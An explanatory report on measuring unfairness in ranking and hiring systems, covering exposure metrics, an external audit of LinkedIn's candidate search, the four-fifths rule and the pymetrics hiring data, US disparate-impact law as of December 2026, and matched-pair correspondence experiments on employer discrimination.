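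**Expected exposure loss.** Diaz and colleagues start from a principle: for a given search, equally relevant items should have equal exposure in expectation. They imagine an ideal system that always places relevant items above irrelevant ones, and shuffles the order within each set. If there are m relevant items, each one's target exposure is the average of the first m position weights, which under rank-biased precision is (1 − γᵐ) / [m(1 − γ)]. The loss is the sum of the squared differences between actual exposure ε and target exposure ε*. Multiplying out the squares gives

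loss = Σε² − 2Σεε* + Σε*²

The term Σε² grows as the system concentrates exposure on a few items, and Σεε* grows as more exposure goes to relevant ones. Σε*² is constant for a given search. A system that shuffled all its items for each request would keep Σε² low, but most of what it showed would be irrelevant. A fixed list with every relevant item at the top is as relevant as possible, but it distributes exposure very unequally. Diaz and colleagues found that adding randomness moves a system from the fixed list toward the full shuffle.

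### How each score responds to a small shift

The ten-item list lets us compare these scores on the same shift. All ten items are equally relevant, and the ratio and attention-weighted rank fairness both treat the favoured item as a group of one. The last row covers 100 million requests, measured in units of the total attention one list receives.

| | No bonus | Bonus, randomised list | Bonus, fixed ranking |
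|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure ratio, favoured item to the rest | 1 | 1.0028 | 2.54 |
| Attention-weighted rank fairness | 1 | 0.9999999 | 0.986 |
| Expected exposure loss | 0 | 0.0000014 | 0.33 |
| Unfairness in attention, one day | about 3,600, by chance | about 50,000 | about 24 million |

The exposure ratio changes in proportion to the shift, so an auditor with enough data can use it to detect a small one. The expected exposure loss squares the shift, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence does so approximately when the difference is small. Halving the shift therefore cuts both to about a quarter, which makes them poor tools for detecting small shifts. The problem arises only in the final step, because the exposures that go into either formula still contain the shift, and an auditor can report them directly.

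Only the measure of Biega and colleagues shows persistence. After a year of the bonus, accumulated unfairness would reach about 18 million, compared with about 70,000 from chance alone. Dividing the total by the number of rankings gives 0.0005, which carries the same information but looks negligible.

Any of these scores can also hide a shift through averaging. If a system shows an item too rarely in one kind of search and too often in another, the item's total exposure may look right. Diaz and colleagues score each search separately for a related reason. A system that balances exposure across searches might compensate an item by showing it in searches where it doesn't belong. Scoring searches separately would still miss the job vacancy that men see in 12% of requests and women in 8%. To find that shift, an auditor has to calculate exposure separately for each audience.

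### The ratio's built-in error

Schumacher and colleagues checked eleven fairness scores against thirteen properties that such a score might reasonably have, and most scores had only a few of them. One property, which the exposure ratio lacks, is that equally relevant candidates in random order get the ideal score on average.

If a coin toss decides whether a woman or an equally relevant man ranks first, and the two positions have weights of 1 and 0.63, the ratio of her exposure to his is 1.58 when she wins and 0.63 when he does. The average is 1.11, so the woman appears to be 11% ahead. If the auditor divides his exposure by hers instead, the man appears to be 11% ahead. For the six job candidates in random order, the average ratio is still 1.07. An error of 7% would hide a shift of a quarter of one percent.

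An auditor can easily fix this by averaging the exposures over many rankings before taking the ratio, which gives exactly 1 in the long run. Or the auditor can use the difference in exposure instead, which averages to zero.

Ratios from different lists are also hard to compare. Under the logarithmic discount, the lowest possible ratio is 0.55 for six candidates, three in each group, and about 0.62 for 100 candidates, 50 in each group. A ratio of 0.62 is therefore the worst possible result for the longer list but not for the shorter one.

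### Whose relevance?

A score that compares exposure with relevance is only as reliable as its relevance figures. Singh and Joachims point out in a footnote that the 0.03 gap in relevance between the men and women in their example could come from 3% of employers being biased. A site that made exposure proportional to relevance would pass that bias on, and its ranking would still score as fair.

The problem is worse when the relevance figures come from the system under audit. Biega and colleagues use such a system's own predictions as the best available evidence. Suppose each of the ten items has a score of 1, and the bonus raises one of them to 1.01. In the original system, which recommends one item per request, the favoured item's share of recommendations rises to 0.1009. Its share of the scores rises to the same figure (1.01/10.01), so by the system's own scores the item appears to get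 the right amount of exposure. An auditor needs evidence of relevance from another source, or has to use equal attention for all as the standard, which Biega and colleagues suggest for cases where people suspect bias and can't confidently correct for it.

The choice of relevance scale can even change which group seems to be at a disadvantage. Suppose group A has an exposure of 0.5 and a relevance of 0.4, and group B has 0.4 and 0.3. Per unit of relevance, A gets 1.25 and B gets 1.33, so A seems to be at a disadvantage. Adding 1 to every relevance figure keeps the groups in the same order of relevance, but A now gets 0.36 and B gets 0.31, so B seems to be at a disadvantage. Schumacher and colleagues found such reversals in a collection of Wikipedia articles ranked by how much editing they need. For two of the five searches they plotted, adding a constant to the relevance figures moved the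 scores from one side of the ideal value to the other.

### Where people really look

Position weights are guesses about user behaviour and can be wrong. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) cites evidence that items which stand out visually draw more attention than their position predicts. It proposes making a system less likely to show lists whose exposure nobody can estimate. Patro and colleagues note that images, fonts, summaries and page layout all affect clicks, and that platforms change their layouts constantly. A platform can estimate its own weights through experiments such as swapping items between positions and comparing clicks, but an outsider usually has to assume them.

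The assumption matters less when an auditor compares two versions of a system on the same page. If an item moves up in the new version, its exposure rises under any weights that fall with position, and only the size of the rise is in doubt. When an item appears first more often but also last more often, whether its exposure rises or falls can depend on the weights. Reporting the results under two or three sets of weights would show whether it does.

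The formula also works for a chatbot that answers with a list. An auditor can repeat the question, record where each name appears, and average the weights for its positions. But the usual weights describe how people scan pages of search results, and there is no obvious reason why people would read a chatbot's answer the same way.

### Exposure is not welfare

Patro and colleagues object more broadly that most research on fair ranking either judges a single list or adds up exposure over many lists as if each view had the same value. They give several reasons why providers' real gains and losses may be quite different from what these methods measure.

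Equal exposure can still lead to unequal outcomes, because users can discriminate among the people a ranking shows them. If employers contact 10% of the men they see and 8% of the equally qualified women, equal exposure leaves the women with a fifth fewer contacts. The value of exposure also depends on timing. A restaurant gains more from a recommendation at dinner time than in mid-afternoon, and a job candidate gains nothing once the vacancy has gone. The effects of separate rankings don't simply add up, because panels of similar products lead users from one item to another and early exposure can make an item more popular later.

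If a site guarantees equal exposure to each listing, a provider can gain exposure by listing the same thing twice. In the ten-item example, a provider with a duplicate would hold two of eleven listings and get 18% of the exposure instead of 10%. Guaranteeing equal exposure to each provider would remove that incentive, but it would also give a chain with a thousand hotels the same exposure as a family with one.

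Patro and colleagues want researchers to study long-run effects with simulations and models of behaviour, though they admit that these methods rest on their own assumptions and that the necessary data are scarce. Their objection limits what auditors can conclude about harm from exposure, but it applies less to using exposure for detection. A provider that loses 1% of its exposure may lose more or less than 1% of its income, but the loss of exposure is still real, and outsiders can sometimes measure it.

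### LinkedIn's candidate search

In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2026) attempted such a measurement on the tool recruiters use to find candidates on LinkedIn. LinkedIn said in 2019 that it adjusted these rankings for gender. Its published method sorts women and men separately by score, then fills each place from whichever group is further behind its share of the candidate pool. The method never compares a woman's score with a man's, so a near-tie between them can't push one group down the list.

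The researchers worked without LinkedIn's permission, using a cheaper version of the product that shows only people within three steps of the account holder's network. Between December 2024 and May 2025 they ran 78 searches and collected about 26,000 candidates. Forty searches were plain job titles, such as "pharmacist". The other 38 combined skills and titles from real job postings, narrowly enough to return a complete list. They repeated many searches on five days. They inferred gender mainly from first names, and these labels matched their own reading of 5,700 profiles 95% of the time. Their labels for race matched those of human annotators only 72% of the time, even with two categories, and the results for race showed no consistent pattern.

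Behzad and colleagues used LinkedIn's own measure, *skew*, which is the natural logarithm of a group's share of the top k places divided by its share of the pool. It counts the top k places equally and ignores the rest. *MinSkew* is the skew of the worse-off group. LinkedIn had reported that its adjustment improved average MinSkew in the top 100 from −0.259 to −0.011, which raised the worse-off group from 77% of its expected share to about 99%. Behzad and colleagues estimated −0.213 in the top 100, or 81% of the expected share, and −0.360 in the top 25, or 70%. Both estimates differ from −0.011 by far more than chance would explain.

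The results are good evidence that LinkedIn's published figure doesn't describe these searches, but weaker evidence of a bias against women. When one group has more than its share of the top places, the other usually has less, so MinSkew is usually negative even when the order is random. When the researchers put the candidates in random order, average skew in the top 25 was −0.105 for women and −0.064 for men, both worse than −0.011.

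A comparison with the random orders is more informative:

| Average shortfall in the top 25, in percentage points | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Job-title searches | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| Job-specific searches | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| Random order, all searches | 2.7 | 3.1 |

Both groups can fall short at once, presumably because some candidates had no usable profile or gender label. In the job-specific searches, women's shortfall was 1.9 points larger than in random order, or about one fewer woman for every two pages of 25 candidates. Behzad and colleagues think chance alone is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though the shortfall varied widely, with a standard deviation of nine points. They also describe the gap as almost gone by the fourth page, but their average shortfall for women in the job-specific searches is 5.3 points in the top 100.

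The audit can't show why women appeared lower. LinkedIn's score combines an estimate of how qualified candidates are with an estimate of how likely they are to reply, and outsiders can't see either estimate. The adjustment may also have changed since 2019.

Unusually, the study followed individual candidates over time. The researchers defined *churn* as the fraction of a group's candidates in the top k who are no longer there on a later day. In the job-specific searches, 45% of the women in the top 25 had dropped out a day later, compared with 38% of the men. A random reshuffle would have removed about 89% of either group. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between searches, women's churn was 7.1 percentage points higher than men's in the top 25 and 3.7 points higher in the top 50, with no clear difference further down. The researchers couldn't tell whether a candidate who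 dropped out had found a job or slipped down the list.

Higher churn isn't obviously a harm. If women hold the same share of the top 25 every day, faster turnover means more women appear there, each for fewer days. Biega and colleagues would want a ranking to rotate candidates of nearly equal merit in this way. Behzad and colleagues worry that a candidate who keeps appearing is more likely to be chosen, which would make a brief appearance worth less. Average exposure for the group can't show whether churn is harmful, because it would be the same whether 10 women stayed all week or 50 women stayed for a day each. An auditor would have to find out how often recruiters contact candidates the first time they see them.

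## Disparate-impact tests and why small shifts pass them

American employment regulators have used a numerical test for unequal selection since 1978, and auditors of algorithms have adopted it. A hiring practice has a *disparate impact*, also called an adverse impact, if it screens out one group more than another, whether or not the employer intended it. An investigator calculates each group's *selection rate*, the fraction of its applicants who are selected, and divides it by the highest group's rate to get the *impact ratio*. Under the *four-fifths rule*, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact.

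If an employer interviews 50% of the men who apply and 45% of the women, the women's ratio is 0.9 and the practice passes. If it interviews only 35% of the women, the ratio is 0.7 and the practice fails.

The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb for choosing which practices to investigate. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted. Under the Guidelines, a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on very few applicants. Failing the test doesn't make a practice illegal, because the employer can still defend it as necessary for the job.

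### Large gaps and real gaps

The 0.8 threshold tests for *practical significance*, meaning that the gap is large enough to matter. Statistical significance means only that chance would rarely produce a gap that large. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual reading of the EEOC's guidance and requires both before calling a gap adverse impact.

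For statistical significance they use the *two-proportion z-test*. If two groups have n₁ and n₂ applicants and selection rates s₁ and s₂, and p is the selection rate of both groups together, then

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

The z-score divides the observed gap by the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce. A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

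Suppose an employer selects 15 of 30 men and 9 of 30 women. The impact ratio is 0.6, far below four-fifths. But the pooled selection rate p is 0.4, so z is 0.2/0.126, or 1.58. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 11% of the time (the *p-value*), so it isn't statistically significant.

The z-test relies on an approximation that works badly for small samples. *Fisher's exact test* instead counts the possible outcomes exactly. Suppose the employer selects 6 of 10 men and 1 of 10 women. There are 77,520 ways to choose seven people from 20, and 4,440 of them split the sexes at least as unevenly as six to one, in either direction. The p-value is 4,440/77,520, or 5.7%, just above the usual 5% cutoff for significance. The z-test gives 1.9% for the same data, which is below the cutoff. With thousands of applicants, the two tests give nearly the same answer.

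### How large a bonus can pass

The four-fifths rule applies to groups of job applicants, but we can use its arithmetic on the ten-item example by treating each item as a group and each request as one chance of selection. With the bonus of 0.01, the favoured item appears in 10.09% of requests and each of the others in 9.99%. The impact ratio is 0.99, which easily passes the threshold of 0.8.

With softmax at temperature 1, a bonus of b makes the ratio exp(−b), however many items there are. The ratio falls to 0.8 when b is ln(1.25), or about 0.223.

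| Bonus | Impact ratio | Recommendations moved per day | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 90,000 | passes |
| 0.05 | 0.951 | 459,000 | passes |
| 0.10 | 0.905 | 937,000 | passes |
| 0.20 | 0.819 | 1,949,000 | passes |
| 0.223 | 0.800 | 2,194,000 | passes |
| 0.23 | 0.795 | 2,269,000 | fails |

At a shift of 0.223, each of the nine other providers loses about 244,000 recommendations a day, worth $12,200 at five cents each. If the favoured item is slightly worse, so that each swap costs a user two cents, users together lose about $16 million a year.

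The bonus needed to reach the test's limit depends on how the system uses its scores. At a temperature of 1/8, a bonus of 0.028 is enough. If the ranker is deterministic and the users are identical, any bonus makes it fail, because the other nine items never appear and their ratio is zero.

More data would not solve this problem. The z-test needs two separate samples, so the company could compare a day's log with the bonus of 0.01 to a day's log without it. With 100 million requests in each, z is about 21, which is far too large to be due to chance. The shift still passes because a difference must also be practically significant to fail, and this one does not cross the 0.8 threshold. Dropping that threshold would catch the shift, but on samples this large the z-test would then also flag differences of a hundredth of a percentage point, most of which don't matter.

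Gaps that are small enough to pass the test at each stage of a process can also add up to a gap that fails it. Suppose a job site's candidate generation, its ranking and the employer's screening each have an impact ratio of 0.9 for women. An auditor who tests each stage separately will pass all three, yet women get through the whole process at 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, of the men's rate.

### Clicks and other rare outcomes

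The four-fifths rule allows a gap of up to a fifth of the higher selection rate, so the rarer the outcome, the smaller the gap it allows. If 0.10% of men and 0.07% of women who see an ad click on it, the ratio is 0.7 and the ad fails, though the gap is only three clicks per 10,000 showings. A lender that approves 99% of men and 80% of women has a ratio of 0.81 and passes, though it refuses women 20 times as often as men.

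The ratio is also very noisy when outcomes are rare. Suppose a platform shows an ad 10,000 times to men and 10,000 times to women, and both groups have a true click rate of 0.1%. Each group will produce about ten clicks, give or take three. In about 60% of such trials, the ratio of the lower click rate to the higher one will fall below 0.8 by chance. An auditor who relied on the ratio without a significance test would therefore report adverse impact more often than not, even though there is none.

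The result of a disparate-impact test can depend on whether it counts requests or people. In the earlier example, the system showed the job vacancy in 12% of men's requests and 8% of women's. The ratio per request is 0.67, which clearly fails. But each person makes 50 requests, so 98.5% of the women and 99.8% of the men see the vacancy at least once, and the ratio per person is 0.99. Both calculations are correct, so a company could easily pass if it were allowed to choose between them after seeing the results. It could also pass per request by narrowing the gap to 11.1% and 8.9%, but about 2,200 more women would then never see the vacancy than if it appeared in 10% of everyone's requests.

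For clicks, the ratio has the advantage that it doesn't shrink with the click rate, as the difference does. If 1% of the people who see any of the ten items click on it, the favoured item gets clicks in 0.1009% of requests and each of the others in 0.0999%. The difference is now only a thousandth of a percentage point, but the ratio is still 0.99. An auditor who reports both figures and the number of requests gives readers enough to judge the gap.

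### Four million job applications

Bommasani and colleagues obtained the records of pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for large employers. The data cover December 2018 to December 2022 and contain 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Theirs is the first study of one vendor's working hiring algorithms across many employers.

Applicants to these positions played 12 or 16 online games, which measured traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and trust. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 of the client's current employees from those of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5. The average position drew 2,404 applications, so an employer was unlikely to look at anyone pymetrics had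 not recommended.

Across all the positions together, the results pass:

| | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1 |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 |

The gap between Black and White applicants is certainly not due to chance. The study's figures imply about 155,000 applications from Black applicants and at least 480,000 from White applicants, which would give a z-score of about 40. The gap still passes the four-fifths test because the impact ratio, 0.90, is above the 0.8 threshold.

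Bommasani and colleagues argue that pooling misapplies the rule, which regulators designed for one employer filling one kind of job. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' summary for general readers, illustrates this with an imaginary tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 White people apply for each job. The tool recommends 80% of Black and 60% of White applicants for the warehouse job, and 30% of Black and 50% of White applicants for the finance job. Across both jobs, it recommends 55% of each group, so the pooled ratio is 1, but the ratio for the finance job alone is 0.6.

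Pooling jobs can also raise a false alarm. Suppose the tool recommends 80% of warehouse applicants and 20% of finance applicants, with the same rates for Black and White applicants in each job. If three-quarters of White applicants choose the warehouse and three-quarters of Black applicants choose finance, the pooled rates are 65% for White applicants and 35% for Black applicants, a ratio of 0.54.

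### Testing hundreds of positions at once

If a vendor treated everyone equally in 772 positions, testing each position separately at the 5% level would still produce about 39 statistically significant gaps. Bommasani and colleagues therefore limited the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false alarms among the cases that a procedure flags.

They used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. If an auditor runs m tests and flags every p-value below a cut-off t, chance should produce at most about m × t false alarms. If k tests fall below the cut-off, the share of flagged results that are false alarms is about mt/k. To keep that share to 5%, t can be at most 0.05 × k/m. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × i/m, where i is its place in the list, and flags it and everything before it.

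With five tests, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. Suppose the p-values are 0.003, 0.015, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.40. Only the first three are within their limits, so the auditor flags those. Without the correction, the auditor would also have flagged the fourth.

The pymetrics positions gave these results:

| | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
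| Black applicants | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Asian applicants | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Hispanic applicants | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White applicants | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

For Black applicants, 10.6% is 82 positions, and the procedure is designed to allow about four false alarms among them on average. The correction removed another 54 positions, some of which probably have real gaps. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the uncorrected results may matter just as much to an enforcement agency, which can investigate individual employers and look for other evidence.

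The 82 positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. If the models for those positions had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most selected group, 11,513 more of their applications would have advanced. For Asian applicants, the shortfall is 29,320 applications, across positions that received 14.7% of all applications from Asian applicants.

The gaps in the flagged positions are large. Dividing each shortfall by the number of applications gives an average recommendation rate about 29 percentage points lower for Black applicants than for the most selected group, and 25 points lower for Asian applicants. The shortfalls exclude every position with a ratio between 0.8 and 1, where losses could be substantial. If every position recommended 58.3% of White applicants and recommended Black applicants at 81% of that rate, no position would fail, but Black applicants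 would lose about 17,100 recommendations, nearly 50% more than they lost in the positions that did fail.

Pymetrics aimed to remove adverse impact from each model before release. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers found that it did constrain the seven models they inspected. But a model that passes on test data can still fail in use if the applicants differ from the people in the test.

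### Missing race data, and what the ratio leaves out

About 60% of the applicants did not report their race. Bommasani and colleagues had no names from which to guess it, so they left those applicants out. They also followed EEOC guidance and tested only positions where at least 30 applicants reported their race, so fewer than half of the 1,746 positions appear in the results for Black applicants. The 10.6% is a share of the positions tested, and the rate in the rest is unknown.

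The researchers expect that the missing data make them underestimate the total. This is surely true of the number of people affected, since some applicants to flagged positions who gave no race must be Black or Asian. It is less certain for the size of the gaps. If Black applicants who did well in the games were less likely to state their race than those who did badly, the recorded gap would be too large, and the reverse pattern would make it too small.

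Nor do the data show how well anyone would have done the job. Some of the rejected applicants might have been poor employees, and some of the models might have been useless at telling the difference. The study also can't say whether pymetrics could have built an equally good model with a smaller gap. These questions don't affect the finding of adverse impact, but a court would have to answer them before calling a practice illegal. (The same records show that some people were turned down for every position they applied to, a different kind of harm that concerns how losses accumulate.)

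### The argument over disparate impact

Disparate-impact tests are based on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination in employment. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required workers to have a high school education or pass an intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black applicants disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. Lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that the law was aimed at the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives.

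Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into the statute in 1991. The person suing must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

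The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, makes the fullest recent case against disparate-impact liability. Its main argument is that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so an employer who wants to avoid lawsuits has a reason to adjust its decisions by race, which is itself discrimination. It gives the example of the New Haven, Connecticut, fire department, which threw out the results of a promotion exam because White firefighters had done better than others. The Supreme Court held in 2009 that this broke the law. The opinion also argues that Title VII bans actions taken "because of" race, and promises equal treatment rather than equal results.

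The Office of Legal Counsel would keep disparate impact only as a way of finding probable intentional discrimination. Courts would presume that tests and background checks are related to the job, and only irrational or arbitrary practices could create liability. A plaintiff would have to prove that the practice itself caused the gap and produce evidence of an equally effective alternative.

The worry about incentives is reasonable, and auditors of algorithms can see the incentive's effects. LinkedIn's gender adjustment and pymetrics's efforts to meet the ratio both look like the kind of group-conscious design criticized in the opinion, though the people who lose from them would be harder to identify than those in New Haven.

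The case for disparate-impact liability starts, as *Griggs* did, from the point that a requirement unrelated to the job harms a rejected applicant just as much when nobody intended it. This matters more for algorithms than it did for Duke Power. The pymetrics models judged people on games that made no overt reference to race, and there may have been no intent to discover. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, a law firm's commentary, reports that EEOC commissioner Kalpana Kotagal made a similar point when she objected to the agency's retreat, citing the growing use of AI hiring tools that can contain "inherent biases". The theory also protects more people than its critics tend to suggest, since plaintiffs of all races commonly rely on it, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*.

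Both sides agree that a gap in selection rates doesn't prove discrimination by itself, and they differ mainly over who should have to explain the gap. Employers and vendors hold the data on how their models work, so a rule that leaves nearly all the explaining to rejected applicants would make most algorithmic cases very hard to bring. That seems a more serious problem than the opinion allows for. On either view, though, a selection-rate ratio of 0.99 would rarely support a discrimination claim.

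### The law in December 2026

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact liability. A 2025 executive order called for ending its use "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away from Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026), and the EEOC decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact.

The EEOC plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the agency scheduled a final rule for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. The agency has sent the rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, but there were no news reports of a final rule by early December. The EEOC announced on October 29 that its commissioners had voted the day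 before to rescind a separate document, its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records, which does not contain the four-fifths rule. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has already removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*.

*US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026) reports that the EEOC's commissioners also voted 2–1 in July to propose ending the annual reports on race and sex that larger employers have filed since 1966. The agency's chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate in order to diversify. Former Democratic commissioners and civil rights groups replied that the agency would lose a critical tool for finding patterns of discrimination. A separate proposal would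 end the Guidelines' requirement that employers keep records for analysing selection by race, sex and ethnicity. Without such records, an outsider could not calculate an impact ratio.

Disparate impact has also applied to lending and to housing, where it was part of the Justice Department's case against Meta over housing ads. Federal agencies have pulled back here too. In *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, Berry (2026) reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission had stopped enforcing such claims. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has rolled back its protections against lending discrimination, and Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes a second lawsuit to overturn that change.

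Title VII hasn't changed. The Justice Department's opinion doesn't bind the courts, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims. The four-fifths rule never had the force of law, because the EEOC can issue binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting (EEOC, 2026). Withdrawing the Guidelines would remove an accepted method of defending a hiring test, but employers would still be liable for the test's effects. The National Law Review notes that nobody knows whether courts will keep treating the Guidelines' principles as persuasive.

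Some states and cities, by contrast, are adopting their own disparate-impact standards and requiring audits of hiring software. New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, is the best-known example. It requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios by sex and race each year and to publish the results, but it sets no minimum ratio.

Bommasani and colleagues found two weaknesses in the city's audit law. First, the city's guidance lets a vendor combine data from several employers, and its worked example appears to merge everything into one calculation. Pymetrics would have reported a ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants by that method, which would have hidden the 82 positions where they fared much worse. The researchers want auditors to report each position separately. Second, they cite research showing that employers decide for themselves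 whether the law covers their software. When an employer publishes no audit, an outsider usually can't tell whether it is breaking the law or has concluded that the law doesn't apply.

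## Audit experiments with matched pairs

The pymetrics records show that the company's software recommended Black applicants less often than White applicants. The applicants also differed in how they played the games, so the records can't show whether employers or software would treat the same person differently under another name. To test that, an auditor has to run an experiment that changes only one attribute.

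### Why randomising one attribute works

In a *correspondence experiment*, researchers send employers fictitious job applications and count the replies. In the best-known example, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job ads in Boston and Chicago newspapers. Résumés with names like Emily and Greg received 50% more callbacks than equivalent résumés with names like Lakisha and Jamal, according to BFI's *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024), a University of Chicago research brief.

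If a researcher sent the same résumé to 100 employers under the name Emily or Lakisha, 20 might contact the applicant under either name, 75 under neither, four only under Emily and one only under Lakisha. Emily's contact rate would be 24% and Lakisha's 21%, so the average effect of the name would be 3 percentage points, although the name would change five employers' decisions.

If each employer sees the résumé under only one name, nobody can observe how that employer would have responded to the other. So the researcher tosses a coin for each vacancy to choose the name. The choice then doesn't depend on whether the employer is short of staff, or on anything else that affects replies, including factors the researcher has never thought of. In a large sample, the two names therefore go to similar employers on average, and the gap between the two contact rates estimates the average effect of the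 name.

A *matched pair* is two inputs that are identical except for the attribute under test. Sending both to the same employer or system makes the estimate of that attribute's effect more precise, because differences between employers don't affect the comparison. Two identical résumés would look suspicious to a human employer, so in those experiments researchers vary the other details at random.

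The design also works on the invented system, where the job vacancy appears in 12% of men's requests and 8% of women's. An auditor could create a male and a female account with the same history and send 50 requests from each. The vacancy should appear about six times for the man's account and about four times for the woman's. But in about 31% of such pairs, it would appear at least as often for the woman's account by chance. Over 100 pairs, the average difference would be two appearances, with a *standard error*, or typical sampling error, of 0.3.

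### 83,000 applications to 108 employers

In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) used paired applications to compare companies with one another. They chose 108 firms, nearly all from the Fortune 500, which employed about 15 million people. At each firm they aimed to apply for 125 entry-level jobs, each in a different county, so that no single manager or local labour market would dominate the result.

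The researchers planned to send four pairs of applications to each job, a day or two apart. In each pair, one applicant had a distinctively White first name and the other a distinctively Black one. A name counted as distinctive if more than 90% of people with it belong to that race. Schools, work histories and ages varied at random. They sent 83,643 applications and recorded whether the employer phoned, emailed or texted within 30 days.

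Employers contacted 25.1% of the White applicants and 23.0% of the Black applicants. After adjustment for the other characteristics, the gap was 2.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.7 to 2.4. That is roughly 860 lost contacts among 41,806 Black applications. The impact ratio is 0.92, so the employers as a group would pass the four-fifths test.

The average gap between men and women was almost exactly zero, but some firms favoured men and others favoured women. The standard deviation of the gap across firms was 2.7 points.

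### Separating small gaps from noise

The average is precise because it uses every application. A single firm received at most about 1,000, and for the firms with the clearest gaps the standard errors still ran from 1.4 to 2.5 points. Estimates this noisy vary a lot even if every firm behaves identically. Kline and colleagues removed the noise from the spread with this relationship:

variance of true gaps = variance of estimated gaps − average squared standard error

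For example, if the estimates had a standard deviation of 5 points and standard errors of 4, the true gaps would have a standard deviation of 3, because 5² − 4² = 3². For race, the calculation gave a standard deviation of 1.9 points, nearly as large as the average gap. The researchers checked this using the covariance between firms' gaps in different periods, since random errors in one period are unrelated to those in another. This gave a standard deviation of 1.7 points, and the same method across states gave 1.8, so the differences between firms persist.

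The next step is *empirical Bayes* estimation, which uses the whole set of firms to improve the estimate for each one. In its simplest form, it pulls a firm's estimated gap toward the average:

improved estimate = w × firm's gap + (1 − w) × average gap

w = variance of true gaps / (variance of true gaps + firm's squared standard error)

The weight w is smaller when the firm's own data are noisier. The firm with the clearest evidence against it, an auto dealer or service company, had an estimated gap of 9.5 points with a standard error of 1.97. Using the unrounded spread of 1.85, w is 0.47, and the improved estimate is 0.47 × 9.5 + 0.53 × 2.1, or about 5.6 points.

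That formula works best if the true gaps follow a bell curve, and they don't. Kline and colleagues therefore estimated the shape of the distribution by *deconvolution*. They searched for a smooth distribution of true gaps that would reproduce the observed estimates once the known sampling errors were added. The resulting distribution has a long tail, with most firms discriminating mildly and a few favouring White applicants by more than 5 points. Because such firms exist, the auto company's high estimate is less likely to be a fluke, and its improved estimate rises from 5.6 to 8.4.

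The top fifth of firms account for 46% of the lost contacts and the bottom fifth for less than 5%. Hardly any applicant could detect this harm, but much of it comes from about 20 companies that a regulator could investigate.

Discrimination may be even more concentrated within firms. Kline and colleagues calculated from the variation between jobs that at least 7% of the jobs discriminate. If only 7% do, each of those would have a gap of about 29 points and the other 93% would have none. Smaller gaps at many more jobs could produce the same average, and eight applications per job are too few to tell which is closer to the truth.

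### Which firms, and in what order?

Kline and colleagues tested each firm's gap against zero to identify firms that discriminate at all, and limited the false discovery rate to 5%. They used a refinement of the Benjamini–Hochberg correction that estimates how many firms are unbiased, whereas the original allows for the possibility that all of them are. Unbiased firms' p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so if all 108 firms were unbiased, about 49 would have p-values above 0.55. Only 19 had p-values that high, which suggests that at most 39% are unbiased.

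The estimated share of false alarms is then 0.39 × 108 × the cut-off, divided by the number of firms flagged. A cut-off of 0.0257 flags 23 firms, of which an estimated 4.7%, or about one, are false alarms. The ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg correction would flag 15 firms on the same p-values.

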